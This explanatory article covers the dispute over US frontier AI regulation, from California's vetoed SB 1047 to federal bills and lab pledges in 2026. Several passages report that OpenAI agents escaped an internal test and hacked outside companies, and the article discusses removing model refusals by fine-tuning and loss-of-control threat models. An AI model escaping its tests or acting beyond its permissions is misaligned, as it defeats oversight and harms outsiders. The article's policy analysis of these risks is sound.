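# Regulating frontier AI for catastrophic risk: the dispute over startups, open models and censorship

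## Frontier models, open weights and the bill that began the dispute

Frontier AI regulation is law aimed at the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is meant to prevent a small set of catastrophes that such models might cause or help people cause: mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, and serious harm by AI systems acting on their own. Supporters want to place binding duties on developers before such a catastrophe happens. Opponents reply that the duties would burden small companies, end the free release of powerful models, or give officials power over speech. In the United States, the argument took shape in 2024 around a California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed.

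### Making a model and releasing it

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that is adjusted in training and helps determine how inputs become outputs. Training starts with essentially random weights. The developer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually does, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, produces a model with broad knowledge and skill. In shorter rounds of training, the developer then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as a request for help with a nerve agent. Anyone who has the weights can train the finished model further, which is called fine-tuning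 and usually costs a tiny fraction of the original run.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, a definition that is hard to write into a statute. Legislators mostly rely instead on the amount of computation used in training, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a law applies. Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. However, it measures the effort put into a model and only indirectly its danger, which became the governor's main reason for rejecting SB 1047.

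Many frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. This closed arrangement gives the developer a good deal of control after release, though its safeguards can still fail. The company can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, shut the accounts of people who keep trying, patch a safeguard once somebody has found a way around it, and withdraw the model altogether.

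When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests or close their accounts. Because the model's trained refusals are encoded in its weights, a user with some skill and hardware can remove them by fine-tuning. Releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies already downloaded. Developers of open models don't dispute this loss of control. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance wrote on behalf of a coalition of companies and universities that developers by design no longer control a model once a third party has downloaded it.

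Open weights are useful for the same reason they are hard to police. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told the bill's author that open models lower the cost of entry for startups and universities, and that researchers and regulators can test them more easily than closed ones. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research non-profit, and Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models. When the AI Alliance issued its statement, it counted over 600 modified versions of Llama 3, a model Meta had released that spring, on Hugging Face alone.

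### The harms in view and the tools available

American frontier laws name particular routes to catastrophe and leave other harms to other statutes. In SB 1047 the California State Legislature called the outcome a "critical harm" and listed these routes:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for, with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
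- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Later US laws and bills keep much the same routes, often setting the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not be held responsible for a model that repeated a textbook.

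A legislature has several tools for reducing these risks. The mildest is transparency, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework (its plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks) and perhaps its test results, but lets the company decide what goes in the plan. Incident reporting adds a duty to tell the government, by a deadline, when something has gone wrong. An independent audit checks whether the company did what it promised in its plan. Liability makes a developer pay for harm caused by its carelessness. The strongest tool is pre-release approval, which requires the state to agree before a model is released, roughly as regulators do with new medicines.

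The choice among them depends partly on how much anyone knows about making models safe. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, argued in a letter to the governor that transparency alone would let a company announce a weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also considered detailed government rules premature, because methods of reducing risk still looked more like research problems than established practice. The company therefore favoured holding developers accountable for outcomes, for instance through liability, and thought prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years.

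### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate approved a first version 32–1 in May, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The margins had narrowed by late August, when the Assembly voted 48–16 and the Senate's final vote was 30–9, according to the encyclopedia article under the bill's full name, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

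The bill as passed covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency would reset the FLOP thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

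Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, have the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later modification of the model, and when the developer would order a shutdown. Its requirements had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

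The remaining duties were ongoing. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance each year. A senior officer would sign an annual statement to the attorney general, and developers would have to report safety incidents to the same office within 72 hours. Employees who reported dangers would be protected from retaliation, and operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

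The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation, if the violation caused death, injury or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, before any damages. The attorney general could also ask a court for an order against the developer. SB 1047 combined the first four tools but not the fifth. No agency had to approve a model, and developers had up to 30 days after release to submit the first compliance statement.

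### The objections

Opposition grew over the summer. In June, Y Combinator, which funds and coaches young startups, organised a letter against the bill whose signatories included roughly 140 AI startups, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The signatories objected that developers often cannot foresee how people will use a model, and that liability for misuse would discourage investment. At the time, the bill required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the letter warned that they could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

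That last claim was overstated, because perjury requires a knowing falsehood. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2024), largely conceded this in a letter to Wiener and made a better argument, that officers would have to swear to things nobody can state precisely, such as the size of the harms a model might enable or the chance that the safety plan would fail. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. Startups would have to pay outside counsel for work that large companies could give to their legal departments.

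The firm also disputed Wiener's assurance that the bill spared startups. It argued that training computation was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed FLOP threshold would soon cover many more models, and that several startups in its own portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Part of this argument is inconsistent with the bill's text. In its letter, a16z cited at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a sign that the limit was already close, but that figure applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and these three had used the computation to train from scratch. Under the final text, cheaper computing also could not by itself bring a company under the law, because the $100 million cost test applied as well. The firm's objections were stronger on fine-tuning, for which the draft set no minimum cost, and on people who merely modified a covered model,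 whose position under the bill was unclear.

Developers of open models had a different worry. The spring draft called for a shutdown capability that covered a model and all its derivatives, and the AI Alliance asked how anyone could provide that for files on other people's computers. *Lies and deception*, an article attacking a16z's campaign, quotes Wiener's reply that the bill had never required shutdown of derivatives outside the developer's control. The text that passed explicitly limits shutdown to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controls. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face pressed the broader question of responsibility, writing that the maker of a word processor cannot give reasonable assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note.

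Startups stood to lose even if they never trained a covered model. They build on models that bigger companies give away, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported fears that Meta and others would stop doing so to limit their liability. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, told Bloomberg Law that the bill might end up protecting Big Tech. But The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google and Meta both wrote to lawmakers opposing it, and according to ThePrint, OpenAI said regulation belonged with the federal government.

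Some critics thought the whole approach was misplaced. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, told Fortune (2024) that practical legislation would address particular uses, such as autonomous weapons or voice-cloning fraud. The AI Alliance also wanted lawmakers to focus on high-risk applications of models rather than their development.

### The August amendments

Wiener accepted a long list of changes in mid-August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill. The main ones were these:

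| Subject | Earlier draft | Text as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Statements to the state | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, no new criminal liability |
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible without harm or imminent risk | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
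| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost floor | No duties below $10 million of computation |
| Specific tests | Detailed before training | Recorded before release |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |

For startups this was a large concession. A company that adapted someone else's open model for less than $10 million had no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower that figure. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, now judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and feared that badly written audit rules would distract from safety. Democrats on the House Science Committee remained opposed, and wrote to the Assembly speaker that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the standards needed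 to carry out the bill were underdeveloped.

The amendments did less for companies that might publish the weights of a covered model. Such a company no longer had to worry about shutting down copies it did not control, but it still owed reasonable care over what other people might do with the model. Its testing had to account for later modification, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. (Read literally, the definition of a "derivative" leaves out copies fine-tuned for under $10 million, which looks like a drafting error, but the duty to test for removed safeguards applied regardless.) If a cheap round of fine-tuning would undo a model's refusals, and the underlying model could materially help someone build a weapon, a company might well have had to keep the weights private to comply. Supporters could fairly say that this was the bill's purpose, while open-model developers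 saw it as an eventual ban. It would not have had an immediate effect, since the AI Alliance itself had noted in the spring that no openly available model had reached 10^26 FLOP. In a later statement on a possible veto, the AI Alliance again objected to undue burdens on open-source development.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) asked whether a law should regulate models based on their cost and computation or on their actual risks. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so that a large model would face strict standards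 even when it performed the most basic functions. He argued that any workable framework had to be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and keep pace with them.

These reasons differed somewhat from the opponents'. The message contains a general warning about curtailing innovation, but nothing specific about startups, open weights, perjury or shutdown. Its main argument, if anything, supports a wider law that would cover small models SB 1047 left alone. The worry about small models is serious, but the remedy he hinted at, rules tied to the setting of use, is less convincing for this class of harm. Such rules suit a system that screens loan applicants, but it is hard to see how they would catch a general-purpose assistant that helps someone grow a pathogen, since nobody deploys it for that purpose.

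Newsom also disagreed with those who wanted no law. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols must be adopted, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that, on the day of the veto, he also enlisted outside experts to help the state. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener objected that voluntary commitments are not enforceable and that developers of extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

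As of December 2026, three states have frontier AI laws, and the European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Congress has still not settled on a federal bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the main candidate, the FRONTIER Act, and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January 2027.

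## The case for binding rules on frontier developers

The case for binding rules rests mainly on incentives. Supporters, some of whom run AI companies, argue that even a careful developer, left to the market, will take more risk than the public would accept, and that lawsuits and promises only partly correct this.

### Who bears the risk

A developer may lose a customer if its model writes bad code, but if the model helps someone start a pandemic, most of the dead will never have paid for it or had any say in its safeguards. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and they expect an unregulated market to produce too much of it. A developer deciding whether to release a model weighs the income against what it expects to lose through lower sales, damages and a worse reputation, but leaves out the harm that falls on everyone else. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group,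 objected on these grounds to the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced lets the developer weigh the costs and benefits of deploying a high-risk model. The group questioned whether labs with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems" should make that judgement, though it credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment.

Competition adds to the problem. A company that spends three more months on testing bears the whole cost of the delay, and if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the public faces the danger anyway. All the companies might prefer that everyone wait, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive,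 Dario Amodei, agreed that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him on this but on little else. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Amodei also thinks competition can promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

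A little evidence suggests that caution need not be expensive. Alongside the sequel, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei was asking Congress to make his rivals wait too. But it counts against the simplest version of the racing argument, in which investors punish any company that slows down.

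Outsiders also know much less than the developer. A company tests and uses a frontier model internally before anybody else sees it, and the OpenAI agents that hacked two outside companies in July 2026 had escaped from an internal test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a separate May incident involving the software repository RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear. These cases show how much a regulator with a vaguely worded rule depends on what the company chooses to tell it, though they are poor evidence of concealment.

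### Why lawsuits are not enough

Opponents of new rules often argue that existing law is enough, since victims can sue a developer that fails to take reasonable care and prosecutors can charge anyone who uses a model to commit a crime. Amodei, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that society needs both existing law and new rules. He would keep developers' liability to such lawsuits in full, and complying with an AI safety law would not shield a company from it. But he rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety. The blogger agrees, arguing that the incentives are misaligned.

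One reason for binding rules is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release would earn a developer $3 billion but carries a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the public would be better off without the release. But if the developer has only $200 billion to lose, its expected loss is at most $2 billion, so it still expects to gain at least $1 billion by releasing. This holds even if the courts work perfectly and every victim wins.

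The size of today's leading companies weakens this argument somewhat. A company worth over a trillion dollars could in principle pay for the damage in the example, although a disaster on that scale would presumably destroy much of its value. The argument is strongest for developers with fewer assets. This is awkward for supporters of binding rules, whose bills usually place the heaviest duties on the richest companies. But the argument applies strongly to rich companies too when the harm is mass death, because damages can't be paid to the dead and no company could compensate the survivors of a pandemic for what they had lost.

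To win a lawsuit, a victim would also have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, when most of the evidence sits on the developer's own servers. Courts might struggle to say what reasonable care means in a field with few settled practices. Published safety plans and outside audits would help with both problems by creating a record and a standard for judging the company. This is a reason to see regulation and liability as complements, as Amodei does.

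Criminal law mostly applies to the attacker, and it punishes after the event. The threat of prison may not deter someone prepared to release a pathogen. If an AI system does serious damage on its own, there may be no person whose intent a prosecutor could prove. Liability and criminal law may still be enough for smaller harms. The case for acting earlier depends on the harm being too large to put right, which is why these laws and bills cover only catastrophes.

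### Promises under pressure

In theory, companies could solve the problem themselves by promising to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, and several have made similar promises. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists three of them. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could not keep their systems safe. Anthropic had pledged in 2023 to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards.

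In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is about the best evidence supporters of binding rules could have, because Anthropic had made caution part of its public identity and still made its willingness to stop depend on its rivals, as the racing argument predicts. The change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it might hurt its business, which is when the public would most want it kept. It does not show that Anthropic was already building models it considered unsafe.

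Companies have nevertheless held back voluntarily since then. Axios reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July hack had forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic delayed its next model in the autumn. Senator Sanders's claim that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its words is therefore too strong. A fairer complaint is that the companies alone decided when to pause and for how long.

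In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company much like an employee's, and OpenAI followed. By December, thezvi judged that the labs were doing useful things but had not delivered the full access they promised, because they also had intellectual property to protect. That explanation involves no bad faith, and it would apply to a legal duty too, but a statute would at least have to specify how much access is enough.

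### Transparency as a first step

People who accept most of this argument still disagree widely about the remedy. Some would begin with transparency, as California, New York and Illinois have done. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs unveiled a federal version, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, in March 2026. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that they were trying to avoid both Europe's heavy touch and the "Wild West" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*).

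The main argument for starting with disclosure is that legislators did not know enough to do more. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules would probably have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write narrower and better rules. As late as January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him calling transparency legislation the right place to start. His account of the early period is somewhat simplified, because Anthropic was already telling Governor Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone was too weak.

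By June he thought transparency had served its purpose. He wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. An outside body would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism.

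Other supporters doubt that disclosure rules can constrain an unwilling company. thezvi values the risk reports that developers publish, which he says often contain alarming or embarrassing facts, but he can't see how to specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. A pure transparency law would also allow a company to disclose a danger accurately and release the model anyway.

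### Audits and government review

Mandatory audits are the next step up and have unusually broad support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already back disclosure and third-party auditing (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Altman has said that independent federal auditing "makes a lot of sense" and that he is open to mandatory testing before deployment, provided it is the right version (thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*).

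Anthropic's June proposal would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that evaluators would also be rated and assigned, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. Developers would issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

An audit need not give anyone the power to stop a release. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that the House discussion draft of June 2026 relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto. The FRONTIER Act, which was based on that draft, added an emergency shutdown power, but thezvi complains that it does not require catastrophic risk to be reduced below any particular level.

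Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review AI models before they reach the public. He introduced the American AI Security Act with Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

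Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace this review, and that private evaluators lack both the capacity and the security clearances. The point about evaluators is strong for weapons, where the most relevant knowledge is secret. But the bill deals with release, so its review would come too late for an accident during internal testing, like the one in July. Its list of capabilities also leaves out a model escaping its developer's control. Amodei's November proposal tries to address the timing problem by requiring a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally.

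Two other bipartisan proposals fall in this part of the range. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut down a hosted model or cut off a customer. Lieu's office presented it as a response to the July hack and a way to give the federal government clear authority over a rogue model.

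### Slowing down

Testing models one at a time doesn't stop developers from racing each other. If AI systems increasingly build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, each model might pass its test while the field moved too fast for anyone to understand. This worry motivated "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier labs and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

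The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The most important of these tools is verification. Two senior figures at Anthropic who raised the idea of a pause in June wanted labs to be able to check that their rivals had slowed down, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Without such checks, whoever broke an agreement in secret would gain an advantage. The tools take time to build, so work on them needs to begin before a slowdown is urgent.

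In his September essay, Amodei went further and called for the slowdown to begin. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. His three-step plan was to embed evaluators in every frontier company, coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some cooperation between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to protect the American lead over China during any slowdown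 by limiting chip exports and acting against unauthorised distillation. He did not ask for a ban on open weights, which Anthropic says it has never advocated.

The November sequel turned this plan into five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, lists fairly fully. Three cover risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and the other two are about speed. One would make a developer wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, probably with narrow exceptions for safety work. The other would have a government agency set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without adequate safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent.

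Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. If new models arrived every six months, a developer could use each one to work on its successor for about three months after a 90-day wait, or about five and a half months after a 14-day wait. The shorter wait seems unlikely to slow development much, though a company acting alone has an obvious reason to choose it. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks even the longer waits are too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

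The same article quotes a sharper criticism from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of the essay. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported was an October industry draft that would have displaced some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has now promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing it in practice, though he says he would love to be wrong. Anthropic's support for a specific, stronger bill would settle the question better than another essay.

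### Stopping altogether

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. In September 2026 they announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

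Superintelligence usually means something far beyond human ability, but the definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could plausibly apply this definition to the best models already on sale, and the permanent ban would then cover much of what the temporary pause was meant to cover.

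Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Sanders and Casar partly answer the first point, since their bill would make it US policy to seek an international ban. thezvi wishes Amodei would say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei's other two reasons suggest that he would not. If so, he disagrees with Sanders and Casar not only about the risk of China building it first, but also about whether anybody can make such systems safe.

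People who study the risk also disagree about whether to regulate models case by case. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that this approach will fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do. They argue that dangerous companies would simply get official approval. Yet the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively favours a system that depends on such judgements, in which outside assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk. It gives the example of limiting each company to a 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent, which few people would call safe, and the group warns that the system would be difficult to run competently.

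## The case made for startups and open models

Startup advocates expect safety law to reduce competition, leaving powerful AI with a few rich companies that can afford to comply and may have helped write the rules. This worries them more than the carelessness that supporters of binding rules fear competition causes. Defenders of open models share the startups' fear and also worry that the public will lose models it can run and inspect for itself.

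### The Little Tech Agenda

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, published the political version of the argument in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. "Little Tech" is their term for startups, as opposed to established Big Tech companies. They argued that a successful company starts out fighting the incumbents, eventually becomes one, and then lobbies for rules that newcomers can't meet. They blamed this regulatory capture for government-enforced monopolies and cartels in many markets.

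They wrote little about AI itself and discussed no AI bill or catastrophic risk. They complained that regulators had used investigations and threats to hobble blockchain companies and were now getting permission to do the same to AI. They also objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains and to regulators who stopped big companies from buying startups. This last complaint is hard to reconcile with the rest. Karpf told Gazetteer SF that the real aim was to let venture capitalists sell their companies to Big Tech, which has little to do with competition. A venture capitalist could answer that fewer people would fund startups if nobody were allowed to buy them.

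Andreessen and Horowitz thought startups were losing partly because they didn't show up in Washington as large companies did. Their own firm, a16z, now has a strong presence there. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by February 2026, senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly made the firm their first outside call on AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that the two founders had also joined OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others in putting $50 million into a political fund for candidates who favour lighter regulation. The firm has not always treated Big Tech as an opponent. Four months after the agenda appeared, a16z and Microsoft jointly announced in Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024) that small and large companies could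 work together on public policy.

### Fixed costs and nervous investors

The economic argument is simpler. Suppose a law requires legal advice and record-keeping that cost $400,000 a year, whatever the size of the company. A company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.002 percent of them on compliance. A startup with an annual budget of $2 million would spend a fifth of it. (These figures are only an illustration, not a measurement of what any AI law costs.)

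Complying with regulation takes time as well as legal fees. a16z says that some startups have no full-time lawyer, so a new state law may take engineers away from building the product. Its *Inside Little Tech* describes the earliest-stage startups as teams of two or three people with little time before their money runs out. Finding out which laws apply also takes effort. American Innovators Network (2026), a lobby group backed by a16z and Y Combinator, counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, though only a few of them concerned frontier models.

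Uncertainty about liability can deter investors even if no regulator ever issues a fine. They can budget for a known fee, but pricing a lawsuit over something a stranger might do with the product is much harder. Y Combinator's 2024 letter made this point about SB 1047. Delay is a related problem. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan newsletter article from Amuse on X, asked whether a new lab could understand and meet its obligations under the FRONTIER Act "before its capital runs out". The article concedes that the bill's heaviest duties would not fall on such a lab. Its concern is instead a shortage of licensed assessors.

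The argument from uncertainty is stronger against vague rules than against rules in general. A statute that spelled out what care requires might even make the risk of a lawsuit easier to price. Startup advocates partly accept this. The American Innovators Network warns in *Protecting California’s Little Tech Innovators* that vague or overly broad laws harm startups first and consolidate power in Big Tech, but it asks for clear and scalable regulation. Members of both parties take the concern seriously. In March 2026 Representatives Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill to investigate the obstacles small AI companies face, including regulation (Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Support Small AI Businesses*, 2026).

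### Regulating use instead of development

If rules on building models favour the rich, legislators could regulate what people do with the models instead. Perault (2025), who runs AI policy at a16z, argues for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He observes that no single law governs how companies build computers, but the law does punish a person who commits a crime with one and a company that uses one to harm consumers. He thinks AI law should work the same way. The approach appeals because it puts the burden on wrongdoers and leaves everyone else free to build. A developer also can't foresee all of a model's many uses, whereas the person using it usually knows what they are using it for.

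The firm had made a related point six weeks earlier, when Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, urged governments to base AI policy on evidence rather than "existential angst".

Perault's history is selective, because governments do regulate how companies design aircraft and medicines. His best reply would be that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than an aircraft. That is persuasive for fraud or discrimination, where a court can identify the wrongdoer and compensate the victim, but much less so for a pandemic, or for an accident like the July 2026 hack, which involved no malicious user.

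The firm's position has since become more complicated. Axios (2025) reported that in April 2025 it was still attacking transparency mandates as "extraordinarily expensive" for startups and possibly unconstitutional. That September, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) again argued for regulating harmful use rather than model development. But a16z later drew up nine pillars for federal legislation. The first was punishing harmful use, and the others included protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for model transparency.

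American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by a16z, has gone further. *AI Entrepreneurs Need Champions in Congress* calls for a national policy that regulates the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models, which, read literally, means regulating development. The principle of regulating use rather than development is now largely a division of labour, in which states police harmful use and Congress decides whether to have rules for models. a16z argues that states risk exceeding their constitutional authority when they set rules for how developers build models.

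### Three kinds of small company

"Little Tech" covers companies that frontier laws affect in different ways. Some train their own models, so a rule about development could apply to them directly. Most of these models are small or specialised. *20+ YC startups have recently published machine learning research*, a blog post by the startup Empirical Health, identifies at least 20 Y Combinator companies with papers at leading conferences, six of them in biology or health. Empirical Health trained its own model on 3 million person-days of data from wearable devices. It argues that small teams can do well in biology because progress there depends on access to unusual data as well as scale. The ATOM Project, which promotes American open models, also notes that many US labs release smaller models.

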